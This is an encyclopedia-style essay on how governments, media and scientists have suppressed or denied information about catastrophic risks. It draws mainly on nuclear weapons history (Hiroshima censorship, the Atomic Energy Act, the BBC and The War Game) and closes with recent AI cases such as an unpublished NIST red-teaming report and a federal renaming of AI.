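# Censorship, suppression and denial of information about existential risks

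## What it means to suppress knowledge of a catastrophic risk

Governments, companies and news organisations have withheld or played down information about dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. Most documented cases concern nuclear weapons, and the newer ones concern advanced artificial intelligence. The subject also includes people ignoring such dangers when the facts are available to them.

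A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as many millions of deaths, whether or not humanity would recover. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the narrower category of existential risk as one where the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential, since humanity could eventually rebuild after either. All-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential.

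The difference between a catastrophe that leaves survivors and one that kills everyone matters a great deal to some philosophers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) discusses Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that going from 99% to everyone was far worse than going from peace to 99%, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. The difference matters less for the study of suppression. An official who classifies a report on fallout does the same thing whether the war would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it, and much of the evidence about the effects of secrecy comes from dangers smaller than either.

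### Why the public depends on insiders

People learn to handle most dangers, such as floods, epidemics and car crashes, by living through them and adjusting after each one. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that existential risks allow no such trial and error, and he suspected that people find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster that nobody has witnessed. People also can't work out the odds by counting past cases. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the matter typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%, but he added that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgment.

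The evidence that exists tends to be technical. Nuclear winter, whose history Beard and Bronson (2023) tell in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, is a good example. In the early 1980s a few scientists calculated that soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody could have observed this, so they relied on models that were primitive even by the standards of the time. Newspaper readers had no way to check any of it, and experts still disagree about how much cooling a limited war would cause.

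The people who create a risk also often hold the data on it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use nuclear weapons against what he took to be an attack, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, overruled him. Beard and Bronson note that the incident remained largely unknown until 2002. For some forty years, anyone outside a small circle who tried to judge the chance of nuclear war from past events did so without knowing about one of the most alarming. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI systems also hold much of the evidence about how those systems behave.

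Some insiders have seen it as their job to inform the public. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they believed that public pressure would keep politicians responsible and that educating people was the best way to create it. But when so few people know the facts, the information is easy to suppress.

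### Suppression and its varieties

Suppression means deliberately keeping information from people who would otherwise get it, whoever does it and by whatever method. Censorship, official secrecy and self-censorship are kinds of suppression. Denial is not, although it can leave the public just as unprepared. The four can be told apart by who holds the information, who stops it, and whether the audience could have found it anyway.

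| | Who holds the information | Who stops it | Could the audience have found it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official secrecy | The state, or someone whose information the state claims | The state, by law | Usually not |
| Censorship | A writer, editor or scientist who wants to publish | An authority with power over them | Sometimes, from another source |
| Self-censorship | A person who knows or believes something | The same person | Only if someone else speaks |
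| Denial | The audience, or anyone who cares to look | The audience itself | Yes |

*Official secrecy* is a state's legal restriction on information that it holds or claims, chiefly by classification. The Moynihan Commission, a statutory inquiry into secrecy in the US government, described it in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) as a form of regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. The commission accepted that some secrecy is vital and saves lives. But it complained that outside the nuclear field, which has its own statute, a secret was "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", and it reported an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995 alone.

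*Censorship* means using authority or force to stop others from publishing something they want to publish. The US occupation's control of reporting from Hiroshima is a well-known case. Mathiesen's narrower 2008 definition, quoted in the University of Derby's *The nature of censorship*, covers only expression that its author has already made public, so it fits badly with an article that officials stop before it is printed. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship more broadly. It includes hard censorship, in which an authority uses its power to block an idea, and soft censorship, in which people use ostracism, damage to reputation or the threat of either to discourage someone from voicing it. Soft censorship is real, but it works through the decision of the person under pressure, and it is clearer to treat that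 decision separately, under its own name.

*Self-censorship* means holding back what one believes or knows because of expected consequences, without being ordered to. Kováts and Rónay, in *Self-censorship in academia*, a briefing for the Council of Europe, list four kinds of motive. People fear punishment, think speaking would change nothing, want to protect someone else, or want to avoid trouble and extra work. Self-censorship is very hard to measure because a scientist who keeps quiet out of fear looks the same from outside as one who has no opinion. Kováts and Rónay add that people can also absorb a prohibition so thoroughly that they stop noticing they obey it.

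*Denial* means refusing to accept a fact, its meaning, or the action it requires, although the information is available. In 2002, Bostrom suggested that a mild form of denial, an aversion to thinking about a depressing topic, might partly explain why so few academics had studied human extinction.

The last of the three questions rarely has a clear yes or no answer. The British physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Every reader of *Life* in one sense had the same information, but almost none could have extracted it. A government that wants to keep a fact quiet can often rely on this difference between what has been published and what people know.

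### Knowledge of the danger and knowledge of the means

Information about a catastrophe includes knowledge of the danger and knowledge of the means. Knowledge of the danger, such as the number of times a false alarm has nearly started a nuclear war, helps people judge how likely or how bad the catastrophe is and prevent it. Knowledge of the means, such as a weapon design, helps someone cause it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for knowledge of the means. Spreading it is what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

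Many documents contain both information that helps people protect themselves and information that helps an attacker, so a government can't always lock up the designs and publish the rest. The balloon bombs of the Second World War are a small-scale example. Japan launched about 9,000 paper balloons carrying explosives into the high-altitude winds over the Pacific, and perhaps 1,000 reached North America, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In 1945, a Japanese Balloon Bomb Killed Six Americans*. From a local news item about one of them, ranchers would have learned that the strange object in the woods could kill them, but the Japanese army would also have learned that its weapon was arriving, and where.

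On 4 January 1945 the US Office of Censorship asked the country's journalists to report nothing more about Japan's balloon bombs, and according to History News Network, they all complied. Because this was a request, the episode falls somewhere between censorship and self-censorship. The silence seems to have worked. Japanese officers later told the Associated Press that they had given up on the weapon because they heard no mention of it in American broadcasts. But American forces were also hitting their supply routes and launch sites at the time, so their decision cannot be attributed to the silence alone.

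The ban did its harm in Oregon, where a pregnant woman, Elsye Mitchell, and five children on a Sunday school picnic found a balloon in the forest on 5 May and died when it exploded. Two days later the local paper reported that they had died "by an explosion of unannounced cause", according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Balloon Bombs*. Officials released limited information about the balloons on 22 May and lifted the blackout on the cause of the deaths on 1 June. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* states that Japan had stopped its launches in April. The ban therefore had little left to protect by the day of the picnic, though nobody in Washington could have been sure of that.

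*The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) mixed science, morality and politics more deliberately, as Hans Bethe explained to readers of the *Bulletin*. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, and he wanted the president to reconsider the decision to build the new bomb. He had also sent the article to *Scientific American*, where the historian Alfred McCoy later described what followed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after part of the issue had been printed. When the editor, Gerard Piel, asked which passages were the problem, officials replied that any details could compromise national security. They eventually settled for some deletions and burned 3,000 printed copies.

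The reply to Piel helps to explain why a ban aimed at the means tends to spread. A censor who marks the secret sentences reveals the secret, so objecting to the whole text is safer. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* reported that the commission had also ordered its own scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. Piel said that some of the material cut from Bethe's text had already appeared in print. The plea against the bomb did reach readers in both magazines, but *Scientific American* would have printed none of it if the commission had got what it first asked for.

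The third case went to court. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which Morland said he had pieced together from public sources. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and argued that it could classify even public facts once someone had combined them in a dangerous way. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted an injunction. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches. An affidavit from Bethe, now on the government's side, helped persuade him.

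Warren believed he could separate the two kinds of knowledge. He saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy, and his order covered only the technical passages. The magazine replied that its argument depended on those details. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to demonstrate that secrecy did not keep the country safe. The most convincing evidence was a freelance writer's account of the supposed secret, and removing the physics would have left the claim unproven.

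Knoll's point was valid, but it applies only to claims about whether a secret is still secret, and few of the facts a citizen needs about nuclear war are of that type. A citizen can understand the number of warheads, the record of accidents and the effects of fallout without a diagram of the bomb. Warren himself passed on a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that the problem would return with other technologies. The Federation's example was recombinant DNA research, which might one day reveal methods of destruction that nobody should publish while also raising questions that the public urgently needed to discuss. The government later dropped the case, as the Federation records, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

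### Lies, doubt and indifference

Suppressing information means withholding it, which is different from lying about it. The Oregon newspaper's "unannounced cause" was suppression, and an alert reader could see that somebody was holding something back. Had officials blamed a gas canister, readers would have had no reason to wonder. Suppression and lying often go together, since people who withhold information are tempted to lie when faced with awkward questions, but they cause different harm and a person can be guilty of one without the other.

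Spreading doubt can suppress knowledge that is already public. Beard and Bronson describe how a small number of vested interests worked to undermine the scientific consensus on climate change, which was well established by the 1980s. Anyone could still read the findings, but the campaigns took away confidence in them and gave people who preferred not to believe them a respectable reason for doubt.

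Editors sometimes leave a danger unreported because they find it dull. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, complained that the press had grown used to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and was starting to doubt its "news value". He did not accuse anyone of concealing the danger. His remedy was a second organisation, the Committee of 100, whose members would break the law in ways that newspapers were sure to cover.

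Telling indifference from suppression in a single case is difficult, and sometimes impossible. Clark and colleagues discuss the same problem in science, where journal editors may reject a paper because it is weak, boring or reaches an unwelcome conclusion, but will say in every case that it is weak. Researchers who submit weak papers, meanwhile, are quick to believe they have been censored. Researchers can usually detect a double standard only by comparing many decisions, for example by submitting proposals that are identical except for the sensitive point. Historians of nuclear or AI coverage can seldom run that experiment, so they have to rely on orders, memos and testimony. Without those, the absence of a story is poor evidence that anyone suppressed it.

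Keeping the public uninformed would matter less if it had no effect on the danger, but it is far from settled whether it makes catastrophe more likely, less likely, or neither. The founders of the *Bulletin* expected informed citizens to push governments towards caution. If they were right, keeping citizens uninformed removes a safeguard. Warren feared that the wrong article could help others acquire the hydrogen bomb. Informing people might also make no difference, because most might ignore what they were told, or care but have no means of acting on it.

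## How states withhold knowledge of a danger

A government can keep people from learning about a danger by stopping others from publishing, by making it a crime to disclose what officials know, or by not conducting a study or not publishing its results. The best evidence on censorship and secrecy comes from nuclear weapons, beginning with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only cities ever attacked with them.

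### Censorship after Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Japan's own government was the first to censor news of the atomic bomb. *Roots of Nuclearism* (Hook, 1988) reviews the *Asahi Shimbun*, a leading Japanese newspaper, for August and September 1945. A few hours after the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, officials told editors to "bury the news of the bombing in some obscure place". The next day's *Asahi* reported in a few lines that incendiary bombs had slightly damaged the city. On the evening of 8 August Nishina Yoshio, the physicist in charge of Japan's own bomb project, told the prime minister's office that tens of thousands were dead and almost no buildings were standing. The papers still minimised the damage. They described the expected losses at Nagasaki as "relatively light" and passed on official advice that white underwear gave good protection against burns.

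After the emperor announced the surrender on 15 August, Japanese newspapers were nearly free for about a month. Reporters described the bombings from the victims' side, and some criticised their government for playing down the damage. On 15 September Hatoyama Ichiro, a politician who later became prime minister, wrote in the *Asahi* that using the bomb broke international law and was a worse war crime than using poison gas. The American occupation authorities closed the paper for 48 hours. On 19 September they introduced a Press Code, which according to Hook lasted until 31 October 1949.

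Under the code, editors could print no "false or destructive criticism of the Allied Powers" and nothing that might make people resent the occupying troops. The Civil Censorship Detachment, a branch of the occupation's intelligence staff, enforced it. At its peak the detachment had more than 8,000 employees, most of them Japanese, who checked newspapers, books, films and plays, and sampled private letters and telephone calls. *Knowledge and Power in Occupied Japan* (Grzybowski, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that builds on the main histories of the subject, found that the detachment had no separate category for the atomic bombings. Washington had started planning civil censorship for occupied territory in May 1944, more than a year before Hiroshima, so nobody designed the system to hide the bomb. But the censors found that much of what survivors wanted to print could count as criticism of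 the United States.

The rule was more effective because it was vague, since no editor could know which sentence about Hiroshima would cause trouble. American censors deleted stanzas and whole poems from a collection by Kurihara Sadako, who had survived the bombing. She removed more herself because she had already clashed with occupation officials. The full text was not published until the 1980s. The censors also banned any mention of censorship, so most Japanese readers did not know that anything was missing.

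Grzybowski argues that the ban on doctors publishing their findings about the atomic bombings of Japan helped spread the false belief that radiation illness was contagious. Other Japanese shunned the survivors, who suffered financially and emotionally as a result. People might well have avoided those with a strange disease anyway, but medical reports in the press were the obvious way to correct the belief, and the censors blocked them.

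Censorship of foreign reporters was briefer and less effective. Wilfred Burchett, an Australian, reached Hiroshima on 3 September 1945, and London's *Daily Express* printed his dispatch two days later. He described people who had survived the explosion unhurt but were now dying of what he called an "atomic plague".

George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* got into Nagasaki on 6 September 1945, although the occupation had declared the city off limits to the press. He sent his stories to Tokyo for clearance, and General Douglas MacArthur's censors blocked his work. Weller later said that none of his 25,000 words got through. Some of his reporting did not appear until 2006, when his son published carbon copies he had found after Weller's death. Americans could still read the gist within about ten days, although historians often present the case as a total blackout. In mid-September the *Los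 Angeles Times*, the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Post* and other papers ran articles under Weller's name with much of the same material, some of them including a Japanese doctor's account of the bomb's peculiar symptoms. The *Los Angeles Times* told its readers that censorship had delayed the story. Weller had also turned down an offer from visiting correspondents, who were free of censorship, to file his copy from their aircraft.

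On 6 October 1945 the occupation authorities stopped censoring reporters who wrote for papers outside Japan. They censored the Japanese for another four years, including the survivors and their doctors, who knew most about what the atomic bombs had done.

While Burchett and Weller were filing their reports, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was rejecting accounts of radiation sickness as Japanese propaganda. Whether he was lying is disputed. *Who knew about radiation sickness, and when?* (Wellerstein, 2012) follows the research of another historian, Sean Malloy, and concludes that Groves mostly was not. Some physicists at Los Alamos had understood before August 1945 that the bomb would cause radiation sickness. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, showed little interest, so this knowledge barely reached Groves and probably never reached President Truman.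 Groves asked his medical experts about the reports from Japan, and they told him the reports were unlikely to be true. He also had some reason for suspicion, because newspapers had falsely claimed that both cities would stay uninhabitable for generations, and Japan had made many false claims of its own, including that it possessed atomic bombs.

Groves then sent teams to Japan to check. They confirmed that radiation had killed many people, and by late November 1945 he had stopped denying it, though he told a Senate committee that dying from radiation was said to be "a very pleasant way to die". Later estimates put acute radiation deaths at about 15–20% of total casualties. Wellerstein describes the episode as spin rather than a knowing cover-up.

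I would not let Groves off entirely, and one detail in Wellerstein's account counts against him.

Before Japan's surrender, the Manhattan Project's medical chief listed the conditions under which troops could safely cross a bombed area. Groves passed the advice to the army's chief of staff but left out the conditions. He seems to have had a habit of omitting unwelcome facts about radiation, which is closer to denial than to suppression.

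The historian Janet Farrell Brodie, who worked through a dozen manuscript collections in American archives, takes a harsher view of officials as a group. In a 2015 summary of her study for The Conversation, she writes that they publicised the blast but tried to contain knowledge of the radiation. They confiscated Japanese doctors' case notes, biopsy slides, photographs and films and shipped them to the United States. Four official American teams reported on the medical effects, and several of their reports minimised the radiation. The government classified all of the teams' work as secret or top secret. At home, military officials encouraged newspaper editors to continue a form of wartime censorship, especially about radiation.

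Brodie and Wellerstein disagree less than they seem to, because much of their evidence comes from different months. Groves's ignorance can excuse what he said in August and September, but not the officials who withheld the medical reports for years after their own investigators had confirmed the disease.

Officials had several motives. Brodie found that they wanted reassurance that leftover radiation would not endanger the Allied troops landing in Japan. Those responsible for the bomb wanted people to see it as a regular "combat bomb", not as a weapon similar to poison gas. They were also sensitive about its legality. Hook records that when Japan protested through Switzerland that the bombing was a crime against humanity, a committee of the State, War and Navy departments recommended neither answering nor publicizing the protest. Grzybowski adds that, for security reasons, Washington wanted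 to keep its monopoly on scientific information about atomic weapons. This may explain some of the secrecy about medical data, but it hardly explains the cutting of a survivor's poems.

The public learned different parts of the story at very different times:

| Information | What officials did with it | When people could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the blast | Announced and celebrated it | From 6 August 1945 |
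| Estimates of the dead | Allowed them in the foreign press and later published their own | From September 1945 |
| Existence of radiation sickness | Disputed it until about November 1945 | From 5 September 1945 in Britain |
| Survivors' own accounts in Japan | Cut or discouraged many of them | Freely only after October 1949 |
| American medical teams' reports | Classified them | Mostly after some years |
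| Japanese medical records and films | Confiscated them | After years, in some cases decades |

The death tolls were rough estimates, and Brodie notes that historians still have no fully accepted count, partly because nobody can say exactly which later deaths radiation caused. But the scale was never a secret. In June 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government body, published a report that estimated 70,000 to 80,000 dead in Hiroshima and also discussed radiation.

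The subject reached a mass audience two months later, when *The New Yorker* gave its whole issue of 31 August 1946 to "Hiroshima", John Hersey's 31,000-word account of six survivors. Newsstands sold out within hours, the ABC radio network cancelled regular programmes to broadcast readings of the full text, and the Book-of-the-Month Club sent members a free copy. Hersey described radiation sickness at length. One of the six survivors, a tailor's widow, lost her hair, and a surgeon at the Red Cross hospital worked out the stages of the disease from his patients. Later that year, however, the occupation authorities in Japan refused to let an English-language newspaper print the article. MacArthur insisted in 1948 that he had never banned the book, and a Japanese translation came out in 1949.

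Americans could therefore learn within weeks that the bomb poisoned people, and by the end of 1946 it was hard not to know. They had far less chance of learning how radiation had killed, how many people it had killed and what it did to survivors, because most of the medical evidence was in closed files. Brodie believes the censorship helps explain why the public understood radiation so poorly for so long, but she admits that its effects are hard to determine because so much information leaked out.

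### Secret from the moment it exists

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, the same month Hersey's article appeared. Occupation censorship lasted until the end of the 1940s, but the system that grew out of the act still exists.

The act made a whole category of information secret until the government released it, whereas information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The category, "Restricted Data", covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, explains that on one reading of the law, a physicist's new idea about bombs would be an American state secret as soon as it occurred to her, even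 if she had no connection to the government. In principle, this applied even to scientists in Britain. The penalties for disclosure ranged from fines to prison and execution.

There were serious reasons for such a sweeping law. According to *Restricted Data* (Wellerstein, 2021), the history that Harris reviewed, the secrecy began with scientists who feared that Nazi Germany would use their results to build a bomb first. After the war, officials had similar fears about the Soviet Union, and later about China, North Korea and terrorists. In its statement announcing the attack on Hiroshima, the White House acknowledged that the government did not usually withhold scientific knowledge, and presented the secrecy as a temporary measure to protect the country and the world from "the danger of sudden destruction". If each new nuclear power makes nuclear war more likely, then delaying the spread of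 nuclear weapons by even a few years is very valuable.

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a technical history of the Manhattan Project, something no other nuclear power has ever done. The project's leaders hoped it would give the public enough information to debate the new weapon while helping to protect the remaining secrets.

Scientists objected from the start that states cannot keep a fact of nature secret as they can a battle plan, because any good laboratory can rediscover it. This objection is right about the basic physics, much of which scientists around the world knew before the Second World War. It is weaker against the engineering, which took the United States enormous effort and which Soviet spies worked hard to steal. Secrecy about designs and production methods could plausibly slow a rival down, even though it did not stop the Soviet Union from testing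 its own atomic bomb in 1949.

The *Progressive* case of 1979 tested how far the doctrine could reach, because the government used it to censor a private citizen. Howard Morland, whose article on the hydrogen bomb Judge Warren blocked, was a freelance writer who had no security clearance and had never promised the government to keep anything secret. Ordinary secrecy rules would have given the government little claim on him, but the Atomic Energy Act allowed it to claim the contents of his article as its own and ask a court to stop the magazine from publishing them.

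The injunction held for about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, which covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the case while an appeal was pending, so no higher court decided whether the state can control an idea that a citizen has worked out alone. The lawsuit failed to keep Morland's article from readers and brought a small magazine a great deal of publicity. Harris describes a pattern in which official attempts to hide bomb designs drew more attention to them.

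None of this is an argument against keeping real designs secret. The stronger objection to the act is that officials used it to hide information unrelated to building bombs. According to Harris, the Atomic Energy Commission covertly extended the "Restricted" label to information that "might have an adverse effect on the position of the commission". This included experiments in the late 1940s in which scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium, without telling them, to measure how quickly the body excreted it. Brodie found that the government also classified medical research on radiation and data from the bomb tests in Nevada.

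The Atomic Energy Commission apparently hid its records of patients injected with plutonium to avoid a scandal, since a foreign weapons designer would have gained little from them. The experiments posed no catastrophic risk in themselves, but the same agency controlled much of what Americans could learn about radiation, one of the ways a nuclear war would kill them. The Moynihan Commission found much the same misuse of secrecy in the rest of the government.

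The US government was slow to correct this secrecy. In 1972 President Nixon signed an order that barred officials from using secrecy to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. Hazel O'Leary, who took over the Department of Energy in 1993, declassified more than the department and its predecessors had ever released, including records of the plutonium injections, which had taken place more than forty years earlier.

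### Studies that governments oppose or leave unpublished

Governments can censor or classify existing information, but they can also keep a finding from circulating by declining to fund the research or by not publishing the finished report. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether this was the intent, because there is no banned text to compare with a published one and governments have many ordinary reasons not to commission or publish a study.

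In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand led a proposal for a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. It would be the first such UN review since the 1980s, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, according to the UN press service. China voted in favour, and the other nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* mentions reports that France and Britain tried and failed to persuade other NATO members to vote no. The final vote, on 24 December, was 136 to 3 with 29 abstentions, according to the record of the General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024).

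A Foreign Office spokesperson defended Britain's vote in BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*, saying that nuclear war would be devastating and "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that." The spokesperson added that the resolution did nothing to advance the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first argument is poor because experts agree that nuclear war would be devastating but still disagree about how far a limited one would cool the climate. The amount of cooling could determine whether people starve in countries that took no part in the fighting. Rebecca Johnson, a British arms control campaigner, called the vote ridiculous because it aligned Britain with Russia against up-to-date research.

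Based on what is known, the three governments' votes against the study panel were policy decisions rather than suppression, even if their reasons were bad. The governments hid no existing findings, and their scientists remained free to publish on the subject. Calling the votes attempted suppression would require evidence that the governments opposed the panel to keep its conclusions from the public. The reported lobbying suggests that France and Britain cared about the outcome, but it doesn't show why.

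They also failed. The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and is to examine how a nuclear war would affect climate, health, farming and society over periods from days to decades. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, addressed the disarmament committee in October 2025, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel is due to present its findings in 2027.

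The evidence of suppression is stronger in an American case involving AI. In August 2025 the journalist Will Knight reported in *Wired* on an exercise that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops standards for testing AI, had helped run in October 2024. A few dozen researchers spent two days "red-teaming" several AI systems, or deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. They also found that parts of NIST's own framework for assessing AI risks were hard to apply.

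The agency finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but had not published it when Knight's article appeared. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Knight that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Neither NIST nor its parent, the Commerce Department, responded to his request for comment.

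If the sources are right, this was suppression, specifically self-censorship by an agency. The work was complete, other researchers wanted to use it, and officials withheld it because they expected publishing it to hurt them, apparently without an order to do so. But the evidence comes from a handful of unnamed people in a single article. NIST could also have had a good reason to withhold part of the text, since a list of 139 working attacks partly shows readers how to carry them out. That reason would not apply to the criticism of NIST's own framework, which could only help people who test AI systems for safety. Most of the faults Knight described were far from catastrophic, so withholding the work probably did little harm to public understanding of the largest AI risks.

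The most visible recent government decision about how to describe AI changed the technology's name but withheld no information. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to his speech at the United Nations a week earlier and to a poll of his social media followers. Existing laws, rules and contracts keep the old wording. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term covers exactly what the law already calls AI, although Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

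The White House said it was renaming AI "Super Intelligence" because the new name better captured the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Both descriptions can be true. The order is framing rather than suppression, because a federal scientist who finds that a system is dangerous can still report that under the new name. Private citizens can use whatever name they like, although Trump has called people who stick to the old one "the enemy".

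A government can make a danger harder to discuss by broadening the term for it. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, and many of the gravest warnings about AI concern such systems. In federal documents, the term now also covers any software that makes predictions or recommendations for a human purpose. A proposal to ban superintelligence, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders supports, sounds absurd to someone who learned the word from a government website. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Representative Ted Lieu promised Congress would reserve the term for systems that meet or come close to the researchers' definition.

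So far the new name has not kept the warnings out of politics. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to the head of the AI company Anthropic to complain about "panic-inducing" statements, and used "SI" throughout. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter itself repeated an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Agencies have not fully adopted the term either. Giella found both names on federal websites in December, sometimes on the same page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

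## Pressure and self-censorship in the media and in science

Information about a danger can also go unpublished because the people who could publish it decide not to, even without a written censorship code like the one in occupied Japan or legal penalties like those in the Atomic Energy Act. A well-documented example is *The War Game*, a drama-documentary about a nuclear attack on Britain that Peter Watkins made for the BBC in 1965. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, it looks like a newsreel and shows firestorms, radiation sickness and the collapse of law and order in Kent. The BBC, which had commissioned the film, refused to broadcast it for almost twenty years and insisted that nobody outside the corporation had influenced the decision.

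### The hydrogen bomb and the BBC, 1954–55

The BBC runs its own affairs, but in the 1950s its licence gave ministers a reserve power to veto programmes. *Low Conspiracy?* (Goodwin, 2005) describes how they threatened to use it. In late 1954 Nesta Pain, a radio producer, was researching an hour-long programme on the hydrogen bomb, while the government was preparing to announce that Britain would build one. The Postmaster General, the minister responsible for broadcasting, demanded to see advance scripts of any programme containing information about nuclear weapons.

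Sir Alexander Cadogan, the BBC's chairman, replied on 24 January 1955 that accepting such guidance would mean giving up the governors' responsibilities. The same day, BBC managers agreed to broadcast nothing about atomic weapons for the time being. In February Cadogan and his director-general met Harold Macmillan, the defence minister, and agreed to his suggestion that they file the letters away and keep in touch informally, "without hampering documents". Macmillan said he did not want to keep the public entirely ignorant, but he worried that people would decide the bomb was too terrible for civil defence to be worth the trouble. The Independent's *Churchill imposed nuclear ban on BBC* reports that Winston Churchill, then prime minister, later boasted that the BBC had "very willingly accepted" his demand.

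The minister's letter also affected people who had never seen it. That summer the BBC television programme *Panorama* invited the physicist Joseph Rotblat to speak on the tenth anniversary of Hiroshima. He planned to explain that fallout from a dozen well-placed hydrogen bombs could cover almost the whole of Britain. The producers told him to leave fallout out, so he withdrew, and an astronomer talked about spaceships and satellites instead. One of the producers had guessed from his superior's warnings that there was pressure "at astronomical levels". Bertrand Russell did appear, because the director-general's internal guidance allowed people to argue about whether Britain should have the bomb. The guidance discouraged detail about what fallout does to the body.

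In 1956 a new Postmaster General advised the prime minister that the government's formal powers were limited and that only informal contact could influence programmes. He cited the 1955 meeting as a success. Sir Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary and the government's most senior civil servant, was among the officials at that meeting. By 1965 he was Lord Normanbrook, and chairman of the BBC.

### How the BBC came to drop *The War Game*

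In *Who banned the war game?*, Cook (2017) reconstructs the decision from Cabinet Office files. Normanbrook and Sir Hugh Greene, the director-general, had wanted to shelve the project at the script stage, but senior programme-makers pushed it through. On 6 September 1965 Normanbrook told his successor as Cabinet Secretary, Sir Burke Trend, that the government ought to see the film before the BBC decided whether to show it. Goodwin quotes a letter in which Normanbrook explained that the film might significantly affect public attitudes to the nuclear deterrent. Having spent years secretly planning for nuclear war, Normanbrook knew better than most viewers how plausible the film was.

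Two days later Normanbrook and Greene had lunch with Herbert Bowden, a senior minister. According to a civil servant's note, they "undoubtedly" assumed that the film would not be shown, and Greene offered to announce that the BBC had decided this by itself. The officials they had asked for an opinion had not yet seen the film.

Trend and officials from the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Post Office and the armed forces watched the film at BBC Television Centre on 24 September. They all thought it would increase support for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Three days later Trend drafted a memo, marked "SECRET", on how they might object to it. He suggested that, compared with other violent films on television, it was not a "horror" film they could oppose on grounds of public decency. That left two possible grounds: that the film was inaccurate and misleading, or that showing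 it would be politically inexpedient.

Trend identified no errors in the film's depiction of the attack, but he complained that the film left out the diplomacy that would come before a war and was unfair to civil defence. The historian Matthew Grant, whom Cook quotes, believes a real attack would have been worse than the one Watkins filmed. Trend also thought the film might cause "alarm and despondency" and restart the argument over Britain's bomb, but he admitted that the government would find these reasons hard to defend in public. Research on panic gives reason to question whether the film would have caused such alarm.

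The timing was also bad, because ministers were reviewing civil defence and would soon cut it. They largely agreed with Watkins that it could do little in a nuclear war. Cook suggests that a shocked audience might have demanded more spending on it, which ministers did not want.

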